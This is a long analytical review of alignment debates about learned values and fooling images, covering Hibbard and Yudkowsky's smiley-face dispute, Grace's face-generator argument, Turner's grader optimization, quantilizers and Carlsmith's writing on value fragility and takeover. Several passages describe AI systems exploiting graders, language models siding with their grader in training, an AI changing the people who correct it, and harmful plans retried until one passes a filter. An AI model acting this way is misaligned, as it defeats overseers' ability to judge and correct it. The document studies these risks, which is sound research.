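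Yudkowsky criticized the proposal in a draft book chapter in 2006. He asked whether a network trained this way would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. If it did, a superintelligent AI with that motive might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. He was making essentially the fooling-image argument, eight years before Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

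Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, people will also be able to build recognizers that are more accurate than any human and "will certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the smiley-face scenario contradicts itself, because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a face.

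There is no contradiction if the AI's knowledge and its motive are in separate parts, as they are in Hibbard's design. The recognizer comes from an earlier, simpler machine and is hard-wired into the later AI. The later AI could distinguish smileys from faces perfectly and still make smileys, because the recognizer rewards them.

Hibbard's answer about accuracy is better, because it concerns the recognizer itself. He is also right about the specific example, since developers could label some smileys as "not a face" and train on them. But a search may still find errors in a highly accurate recognizer. A system can outperform people on ordinary inputs and still make mistakes that people would find obvious. For example, KataGo plays Go far better than any person, yet it lost to an attacking program that amateurs could beat.

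### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*. He imagines training an AI on three pictures of smiles, plus pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car labeled as non-smiles. Later the AI encounters a molecular smiley face. A rule that counts this face as a smile fits all of the training pictures, and so does a rule that doesn't.

Far more than two rules fit the examples. A 256-by-256 black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. No realistic number of examples can single out one of these divisions. The learner has to favor some rules over others from the start, and this tendency, called inductive bias, may not match what people have in mind.

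The count is correct but proves little by itself, because it applies equally to lions and starfish, and networks label new photographs of both well. Their inductive bias must therefore match people's fairly closely on ordinary pictures. Fooling images show that the match breaks down far from the training photographs. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on this breakdown and on whether a powerful AI would search that far from the training data.

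*Magical Categories* also makes two objections unrelated to classifier errors. The first concerns cases nobody has thought about yet. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether it is murder to turn off life support for a patient like Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. No one in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how people labeled the pictures.

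The other objection is that even a perfect smile recognizer would give an AI a bad motive. A weak AI could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a superintelligent one could wire their faces into permanent smiles. The recognizer would correctly classify these as smiles, so making it more robust would not prevent this failure, which is causal in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms.

By then, Hibbard had changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper he quotes in his message, the recognizer keeps learning, and agreement from the people it currently recognizes reinforces what it learns. This resembles the discriminator in a GAN, which training keeps correcting. Yudkowsky answers that the AI would then mass-produce things that resemble programmers agreeing that hydrogen atoms are happy. The comparison with GANs supports Yudkowsky's objection, because a powerful AI might be able to change or replace the people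 who correct its recognizer, while a generator can't change the real photographs that correct its discriminator.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mainly about whether the recognizer would learn the right category. Both assumed the AI would care about whatever the recognizer rewarded. Yudkowsky's allies later summarized the danger differently, saying a superintelligent AI will know what people value but won't care.

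In 2022, people argued about whether this had been the claim all along. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communication, or "transmitting category boundaries", which suggests that in 2008 Yudkowsky did think teaching the category would be very hard. His defenders replied that what matters is whether an AI learns the category while developers can still shape its goals. An AI that works out what people meant only after it is too powerful to correct has no reason to adopt that as its goal.

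These positions are more compatible than the dispute between them suggests. On the defenders' reading, better learning helps if it comes early enough. Current chat models can already explain why people wouldn't want a galaxy full of smiley faces, and developers can still retrain them. This order of events is more favorable than the 2008 essay led readers to expect, although a model's ability to explain what people want doesn't mean it is motivated to act accordingly.

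### Grace's argument from faces

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, drew a new argument for optimism from the success of image generators. She was responding to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, in the sense that leaving out a single component could ruin the result. If an AI's values did not include boredom, for example, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

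Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks right. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but almost none of the faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website of computer-generated portraits, have an obvious deformity, though Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. She thinks people may likewise forget boredom when they write down human values from memory, but that a system that learns from many examples is unlikely to.

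Grace also argues that an AI doesn't have to learn human values perfectly. People's values differ from one another, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. If the AI's values differ from human values by no more than this, the future it chooses should be no worse on average than one chosen by another person. More training data should bring its values closer to human ones. Grace makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the values its developers wanted, since its real values could be almost anything.

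Generated faces are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated category without being given a list of its parts, but weaker evidence that it has left nothing out. Suppose 1% of real face photos include sunglasses and a generator never draws any. Each face it generates could look perfect, and you would notice the omission only by comparing many of them with many real photos. Similarly, a model of human values could omit a consideration that matters in 1% of decisions and still give answers that look fine in the other 99%.

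Looking at samples also can't rule out very rare errors. Grace shows eight faces that she did not hand-pick. Eight flawless faces alone rule out only error rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one face in a million is badly wrong would require checking about 3 million and finding no bad ones. Nobody needs that much assurance for a website of portraits. One critic of Grace's post objected that a powerful AI might need far more assurance than a face generator, because a single bad decision could be catastrophic, whereas developers can see a bad face and retrain the generator.

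The distance d is also hard to define. Ronny Fernandez, who thought this was the best part of Grace's post, suggested measuring it by results. Let V be a person's values and U the AI's. Then

loss = V(best world according to V) − V(best world according to U)

This loss can be large even if U and V agree about nearly every ordinary situation, because the best world according to U may be one of the few where they disagree. Fernandez expected the loss to be large even between two people. That makes "small d" a much stronger assumption than it sounds, but it also supports Grace's argument. If handing the future to another person would already cause a large loss, handing it to an AI whose values cause the same loss would be no worse.

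### The most typical face and the highest-scoring face

Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Grace on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He explained that AIs can certainly learn what a face is, but that the most facelike thing they can find doesn't look much like a human face.

Whether Soares is right depends on what "maximally facelike" means. A defender of Grace took it to mean the generator's most typical output. A GAN starts from random numbers, usually drawn from a normal distribution, which is densest at zero. When the defender set all of these numbers to zero in StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of the GAN that Pathak and Dufour studied, the model generated an ordinary face.

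The picture generated from all zeros is not necessarily the most probable one. Zero is the densest point among the random inputs, but the generator stretches some regions and squeezes others, so the densest point among pictures may be elsewhere. The all-zeros input isn't a typical draw either, because with 512 random numbers, most draws lie about 22.6 units (the square root of 512) from zero. The test shows that a generator works well at the center of its input range, where nobody had suggested it would fail.

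Critics replied that an optimizer searches for the highest-scoring output, which can be very different from the most typical sample. The most probable essay, for example, might be a single word, which wouldn't help someone who wants an excellent essay. On this reading, testing Soares's claim means searching for the picture that a classifier or discriminator rates most facelike.

One critic predicted that the result would look bizarre, and that a generator would also start making bizarre pictures if its discriminator stopped learning. Brock and colleagues had already tested the second prediction on BigGAN, and its generator collapsed immediately when they froze the discriminator. The searches against ordinary classifiers support the first prediction, although robust classifiers and a good starting point can make the pictures recognizable.

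Grace's defenders answered that she had never claimed classifiers were robust. This is a fair reading, since her argument is about the faces that generators make. But on that reading, the argument can show that a network is able to learn human values in detail, not that the learned score is safe to maximize.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose one generated picture in a million is badly deformed, and a faulty judge scores every deformed picture above every normal face. Someone who draws a single picture gets a deformed one once in a million tries. Someone who draws 10 million and keeps the highest-scoring one gets a deformed picture 99.995% of the time. The generator is the same in both cases, and only the second person relies on the judge. (Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, disputes that an AI would search against its own values in this way.)

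A defender of Grace then suggested that an AI could plan the way a guided image generator draws, by combining a model of which futures are realistic with a learned judge of which are good. Dhariwal and Nichol's pictures show that this combination can work when the judge alone would fail.

Critics objected that guided generation works by staying close to what is typical. Faces and starfish are common in a generator's training pictures, but the best futures may be unlike anything that has happened before. The guidance formula supports this objection, because multiplying by p(x) rules out anything the prior gives zero probability, however good it is. One critic predicted that a generator trained on pictures without any faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces under guidance. Testing this would be useful because it would measure how far guidance can move a generator beyond its training examples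 before the pictures become incoherent.

### Would more capacity and data remove the errors?

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis agrees with one side that learned models rarely leave out one crucial thing. Diffusion models don't forget nostrils, and language models order English adjectives correctly without anyone programming the rule. But Davis also agrees with the other side that a judge can be right about almost every natural input and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones.

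In one of the essay's examples, researchers trained a network to tell points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere with the same center, in a space of many dimensions. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet the boundary it had learned was wrong along most of its axes, so some points on each sphere fell on the wrong side, even though they belonged to the same distribution as the training data. So when a model makes no errors on a large test set, a search may still find some, even among ordinary inputs.

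Davis therefore treats robustness as a possible crux between optimists and pessimists, and quotes the 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano for that reason. Yudkowsky used "squiggles" to mean oddities in what a network learns, which show up on special inputs that resemble the training data by the network's measure of similarity but not by ours. He predicted that no competitive method of training networks from labeled examples would be free of squiggles by the time people were trying to build human-level AI with machine learning.

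Yudkowsky had another worry that no test of classifiers addresses. He thought that an optimization process powerful enough to copy human judgment exactly might have aims of its own, unlike gradient descent, which is neutral. If it did, developers could not trust what it produced.

Christiano's optimism about adversarial training was narrower. He reasoned that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to correctly classify every altered version of a photograph rather than just most of them. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict that adversarial training would fail even with enough capacity and data.

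Both could be right, because Christiano was talking about altered natural images and Yudkowsky about any input that a powerful intelligence could find. On timing, the evidence so far favors Yudkowsky. Companies are openly trying to build human-level AI, while even on CIFAR-10's tiny images, the most robust published model in the 2018–2024 comparison still misclassified about a quarter of the attacked images.

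His explanation is more doubtful. Davis describes work by Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that networks learn real patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. They altered pictures until a network mislabeled them, recorded the wrong labels as correct, and trained a new network only on these pictures. The new network did well on ordinary photographs. *Discussion and Author Responses*, published in the journal Distill in 2019, also describes a "robust dataset" on which ordinary training produces robust classifiers. So whether gradient descent produces the errors depends on the data. But the researchers needed an adversarially trained network to make that dataset, so their method requires already having a robust judge.

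Davis leans toward Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues found that changes designed to mislead robust networks also mislead people. Commenters on the essay disagree about how much this shows. One points to a vision model with 22 billion parameters that judges objects more like people do. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people go by shape 96% of the time and the model does so 87% of the time, which was a record for a model. A skeptic suspects that the developers were aiming for a high score on this test, and asks why a network needs so much data to acquire a preference that people have anyway.

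The skeptic also finds Gaziv and colleagues' result worrying in one respect. If small, well-chosen changes to an image can mislead people about the animal it shows, people's judgments of right and wrong might have similar weak points, and a perfect copy of those judgments would include them.

### Judging faces and judging futures

The most important difference between faces and values, which Fernandez raised, is that people are nearly perfect judges of whether a picture shows a face but not of whether a plan or a world is good. The training data could include plans that look wonderful to people, and to a model trained on their judgments, but are actually awful. Adversarial training could add more such plans, because people would label the new examples too.

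Image experiments can't test this when anyone can see the right answer. Researchers could come closer with medical scans, where a doctor may misread a picture and a later biopsy shows whether the doctor was right. They could train a judge on doctors' opinions, search for scans that it rates healthy, and see what kinds of disease it misses. The scans would have to come from real patients, because an invented scan has no patient to biopsy. Human values are harder to test, because people can only argue about a case like Terri Schiavo's, with no equivalent of a biopsy to show who is right.

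Our visual systems don't extend reliably to new kinds of input, but one reply to Davis suggests that people generally deal with unfamiliar situations by reflecting, experimenting and telling each other what they have learned. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2008 that people would need full moral arguments to settle most future borderline cases. If so, a model of human values would have to learn how people change their minds, and a classifier that assigns a fixed label to each picture is a poor analogy for that.

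Predicting a plan's results is a separate difficulty, which image classifiers don't have because the whole face is in the picture. A commenter on Davis's essay argues that a business plan's success can depend on tiny details, so there may be no smooth boundary between good and bad plans for a network to learn. Another reply is that the boundary exists and current methods approximate it badly. Either way, judging an outcome can be much easier than finding a plan that leads to it. For example, it is easy to say that winning the next Bitcoin reward would be good, but no manageable set of rules picks out the winning number.

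Image models also provide no evidence about whether an AI would care about what it knows, because neither classifiers nor image generators act on goals. Language models provide some. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied had information about the preferences of both its grader and OpenAI's leadership, and training had made the grader's preferences matter more to its behavior.

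## Would an AI with learned values search for plans that fool them?

It depends on the AI's goal. An AI that aims to find plans its judge scores highly has a reason to look for the judge's errors, but an AI that aims to make diamonds does not. The second AI may still stumble on a plan that fools it, and its idea of a diamond may differ from ours. Fooling images can't show which kind of AI would result from training.

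### Grader optimization

Alex Turner drew this distinction in a series of essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. Suppose people want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. In one design, an actor proposes plans and a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. Turner calls it grader optimization when the actor's main or only aim is a high grade.

Such an actor doesn't care about diamonds. It proposes honest plans until it finds a plan that gets a higher grade by exploiting a mistake in the grader. Turner expects this to happen with any goal, even petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe, so he blames the design rather than the complexity of human values. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor.

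The definition is narrower than it may sound:

- It concerns what motivates the trained AI. Developers can use a grader during training without producing an AI that cares about grades.
- The actor doesn't have to tamper with anything. The grader can be a calculation inside the AI.
- Using a grader isn't enough. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimizer. Someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun is one.

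Turner's warning assumes that frozen judges have errors a strong search can exploit, and that an AI would want to search for those errors. The fooling-image experiments support the first premise. They don't address the second, because the researchers chose the search program's objective. The evidence on motives comes from trained language models, such as the versions of o3 that sided more with their grader as training went on.

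### The diamond example

Suppose two AIs can choose between the same two plans. The honest plan improves diamond synthesis, makes 1,000 diamonds and gets a grade of 1,000. The deceptive plan makes no diamonds, but it involves simulating a malicious superintelligence whose arguments trick the grader into giving a grade of a billion. An AI that values diamonds might reason as follows:

1. It starts with no plan and considers a few possible improvements.
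2. It predicts the results of each and keeps one that would lead to more diamonds.
3. It also decides what to think about next. It could study diamond synthesis, or it could explore plans that involve simulated superintelligences.
4. It predicts that the superintelligences might trick it and that it would then make fewer diamonds. It studies synthesis and never works out the deceptive plan in detail.

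A grader optimizer can make the same prediction in step 4, but it reacts in the opposite way, because a trick that produces a grade of a billion achieves its goal. Pointing out that the grade is wrong would not stop it from pursuing the trick.

If someone handed both AIs the deceptive plan without warning, both might choose it. Turner's argument is therefore about which plans an AI looks for, and it doesn't require the AI to judge every plan correctly. He compares the AI to a man who is kind except when he stays at a particular vacation home. If the man knows this about himself, he can avoid the house.

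Turner also sketched the planner as a short program. It samples five changes to the current plan, keeps the first one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until no change helps. This loop is much like the pixel-by-pixel search by Gupta and colleagues, which kept every change that raised a classifier's confidence and ended with meaningless pictures. The planner could be safer because its suggestions come from a model of sensible plans and because it can predict that some lines of thought would mislead it. Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out, and the ability to make that prediction is the hardest part to supply.

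### How much searching is wise?

Vivek Hebbar, who discussed the essays with Turner, suggested how an AI could come to distrust its own judgment. The AI treats its evaluator as an imperfect guide to what it ultimately values, and uses that evaluator to rate both plans and methods of choosing them. It would then give a low rating to the method "search as widely as possible and take the top scorer", because it expects the winning plan's score to be an error.

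Suppose the true values of ordinary plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the AI judges these plans accurately. Suppose also that one plan in 100,000 fools the AI and gets the highest score, though its true value is −100.

| Plans considered | Best ordinary plan | Chance of being fooled | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.1% | 2.4 |
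| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.5% | −6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | more than 99.99% | −100 |

An AI that knew these numbers would choose to stop after a few hundred plans, even if no one imposed a limit. But it has to know roughly how often its judgment fails. If it wrongly thought that only one plan in a billion would fool it, it would expect to do well by considering a million plans and would almost certainly be fooled.

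### Does every planner optimize a grader?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, objected that human brains choose plans more or less by grading them, and doubted that anyone could build a capable AI that doesn't. After they talked, Turner decided that his writing had been unclear and added the condition that the grade must be the main or only thing the actor optimizes.

Turner also accepted another commenter's way of stating the difference. Almost by definition, people do what feels like a good idea, but only a hedonist makes the good feeling itself the goal. An AI can likewise use grades to choose plans while its goal is about diamonds in the world.

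This answers the objection that planning requires evaluation, but it makes the argument less reassuring. An AI that cares about diamonds still picks plans by their estimated value, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of top-rated options to be overrated, even though it doesn't want to make the curse worse.

### When the values are slightly wrong

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pressed Turner on how an AI would get the right values. Turner had compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares only about what his mother would rate as working hard. As the second child gets smarter, he learns to exploit quirks in her judgment, such as her crush on his gym teacher. Shah pointed out that a mother who tries to raise the first kind of child might instead get one who values difficult challenges. That child would enroll in harder and harder courses and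 get worse and worse grades.

The same could happen with diamonds. Developers might reward an AI for pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. Or they might reward it for wanting to make pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later fill the universe with quartz. This AI isn't fooling itself, since it values quartz. Byrnes similarly argued that what the programmer considers an exploit is, to the AI, an excellent way to make what it wants. These views conflict unless you ignore the programmer's.

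Turner replied that many imperfections don't matter. Someone who values candy has thousands of small habits that lead to candy, and would still value it after losing one of them, such as salivating at the word. Under an all-out search, a grader has to be right about every possible plan, but a value only has to work in the situations the AI encounters. In the essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

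Shah agreed that values needn't be perfect, but said the same is true of graders, which only need to be good enough that the actor can't exploit them. A grader could see the actor's reasoning as well as the finished plan. A grader that sees only a plan to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond may not realize what the DNA does, but the reasoning behind the plan would reveal it.

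Shah is right that a missing habit and a wrong target are different problems, and Turner's candy example addresses only the missing habit. Turner's approach also still needs a good judge during training, when a policy can learn to exploit whatever developers reward. But it could shorten the time the judge has to resist being fooled. If the AI really comes to value diamonds, developers don't need a judge that can withstand every plan the AI thinks of later.

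### Accidents and competition

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI risk, doubted that limited search is safe even for an agent with decent values. People consider few plans, yet they fall for scams, join cults and invent destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and could come across dangerous ideas at least as often.

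Turner answered that most of these cases involve other people who deliberately design ideas to win followers. Dai replied that many strange religions and philosophies come from people who are sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner partly agreed and raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. The table above supports Dai's concern, because the AI in it never looks for a plan that fools it but almost always finds one if it considers a million plans.

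Dai also argued that an AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan would beat an equally equipped one that limits its search. Turner thought the reverse, because a full search wastes effort on absurd plans and the AI must then spend more effort protecting its judgment from them. In the table, an AI that considers 1,000 plans does at least as well about 99% of the time as one that considers 100, but it does worse on average. A reckless competitor could therefore stay ahead for a long time before it failed, which is a serious problem if the careful AI loses its customers in the meantime.

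More search can also correct errors. KataGo was harder to exploit when it examined more positions per move, probably because looking further ahead let it check its initial evaluations against what would happen later in the game. That kind of search uses the rules of Go to test the judge's scores. A search that only compares the judge's scores for finished plans doesn't have this benefit.

### Alternatives to choosing the top-scoring plan

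A designer could also limit how hard the AI optimizes. A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a threshold. Turner objected that a plan chosen at random from those above a high threshold may still fool the grader. The AI could instead use softmax, which favors high-scoring plans without always choosing the best. Dai pointed out that when one score is far above the rest, this is almost the same as choosing the best plan. With the formula used for classifiers, a plan that leads its only rival by 20 points has a 99.9999998% chance of being chosen.

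A third option is to sample plans from a model of what a sensible person might do, given that the plan succeeds. One participant in the discussion compared human planning to a classifier-guided image generator. Another replied that this sampling is a kind of maximization, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. That is true of the distribution as a whole, as in RLHF with a KL penalty, but not of a single output.

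Suppose a language model gives each token of a natural 600-token essay a probability of about 1 in 10, so that any particular essay has a probability of about 10^−600. The model has only a 10^−20 chance of starting to write "good good good", but once it has started, it repeats the word with 90% probability each time. A repetitive essay of the same length then has a probability of about 10^−47. A search for the most probable essay would pick it over any natural essay, but someone who samples essays would practically never see it.

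Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a version of sampling with a precise guarantee. It starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those a person might propose, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. Each plan in that top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all others become impossible. If c(x) is the harm done by plan x, which can't be negative, then

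expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is or which plans cause it. In the earlier example, one plan in 100,000 fools the AI. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% would pick such a plan at most 100 times as often as the base distribution does, which is at most once in 1,000 choices. Its average result would be about 2.6, slightly better than any row of the table, and more computing power wouldn't make it worse.

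This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on KL divergence. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, a policy made certain very rare responses 10 million times as common with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a much larger divergence, about 4.6 nats, but it cannot make any response more than 100 times as common.

The guarantee has a price:

- The quantilizer also limits how often the AI finds something brilliant. If one plan in a million is a breakthrough, the top-1% quantilizer picks it at most once in 10,000 choices.
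- The base distribution must already be fairly safe. Turner asks where it would come from and who would set q. If the base distribution consisted of random sequences of actions, the top 1% might contain few useful plans or none.
- Repeated use weakens the protection. If a harm requires three particular steps and the AI quantilizes each step separately, the harm can become 100³, or a million, times as likely.

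A designer can raise performance by making q smaller, but this also raises the bound on harm. At q = 0.01%, the AI in the example would be fooled 10% of the time, and its average result would be about −6.4. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where a very good human plan is good enough, and they do little to address Dai's worry about competitors who want more.

### Do safety properties have to withstand attack?

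In another forum discussion, a participant asked why the safety properties of a powerful AI should need to withstand an adversary. A chatbot needs this protection because some of its many users try to make it misbehave. But if an AI is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake, and they should fix that mistake instead of strengthening the defenses.

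One reply was that the adversary can be an ordinary part of the AI. Some AIs have one network that suggests actions, another that predicts their results and a third that estimates how good those results are. A planner searches through many sequences of actions and chooses the one with the highest estimate. If some estimates are far too high, the planner tends to choose those sequences, even without a malicious goal.

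A third participant answered that this assumes the planner is in charge. Suppose an AI has learned to value diamonds but would also accept "Liemonds", fakes it can't tell from real diamonds. Training rewarded it for thoughts about geology and synthesis, but never for thoughts about loopholes in its idea of a diamond. It could search for Liemonds, but its training gave it no reason to.

The defender of adversarial robustness replied that training removes only the loopholes an AI can find during training. If a new environment made Liemonds easier to produce than diamonds, a capable planner might soon think of making them. The AI would see this plan as an easier way to make diamonds.

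An AI's learned values need to withstand an adversarial search if its own planner runs one, which depends on the AI's design. An AI that samples a few sensible plans needs much less protection than one that searches for the plan with the highest estimated value. But even the first kind of AI has to cope with new situations, and with people or other AIs that try to mislead it.

### Are slightly wrong values worthless?

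The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a related claim in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), namely that if an AI's values are even slightly wrong, extreme optimization will produce a future with almost no value. The closest thing to a formal argument that he had seen uses the extremal variant of Goodhart's law:

1. The true values and the slightly wrong ones agree fairly well about familiar outcomes.
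2. A very powerful optimizer searches a much larger range of outcomes, where the agreement breaks down.
3. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong values is then no better, on average, than a random one.
4. A random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to people.

Carlsmith says this argument is not airtight, because it doesn't explain when and why the agreement breaks down. Step 3 also holds only if the errors are heavy-tailed or follow some other unfavorable pattern.

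The argument also seems to prove too much. It sets no minimum on the difference in values, so it applies to people as well. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future that repeats one perfect experience forever, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. By this argument, each side should fear the other's ideal future as much as an AI's. At the extreme, you could trust only yourself as you are at this moment, since even reading a book might change your values slightly.

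In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith gives examples where the claim fails. Someone who wants at least one paperclip would be perfectly happy in a world that an AI had filled with paperclips. An AI that cared even a little about what other people want might leave them a good future if it had to give up little to do so. He tentatively expects that many people's ideal futures would look great to other people too.

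Carlsmith also separates this question from whether an AI would seize power. Even if a world run by people would give an AI 99% of what it wants, the AI might still take over for the last 1% if doing so were easy and risk-free. The fragility of values would then affect how bad the takeover is for people more than whether it happens.

### Rules as filters

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods give AIs strange, inhuman drives that would lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith replied in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that this depends on what the drives are for. He grants that slightly wrong long-term goals would lead to a nearly worthless future if a superintelligence optimized for them hard enough. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that are motivated to follow instructions and refuse to seize power,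 and he thinks there is more room for error in these motives.

Carlsmith's reason is closely related to fooling images. A network can label new photographs of cats correctly even if its concept of a cat is somewhat odd. Producing the most catlike picture possible requires a much more accurate concept, because the search favors images that the network wrongly rates as catlike. He argues that a rule against lying is more like labeling. An honest person rules out lies and chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. An AI with a slightly different concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", might rule out the same lies in every situation that matters.

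This is a real advantage, but repeated attempts can still get a harmful plan past a filter. Suppose a filter blocks 99.99% of harmful plans. A single harmful plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. If the AI has another goal that harmful plans would serve, and it keeps trying independent ones until one passes, it will need about 10,000 attempts on average. Borji's search got past a detector in a similar way.

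Carlsmith recognizes this problem, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". He considers it most serious for an AI with many ways to take over the world. He hopes that developers can restrict the options of less powerful AIs and then use their help to make later ones safe. He thinks current chatbots' reliability in following instructions may be enough for those less powerful AIs, if it carries over to them. He would still consider it extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence with alien motives to turn down opportunities for power.
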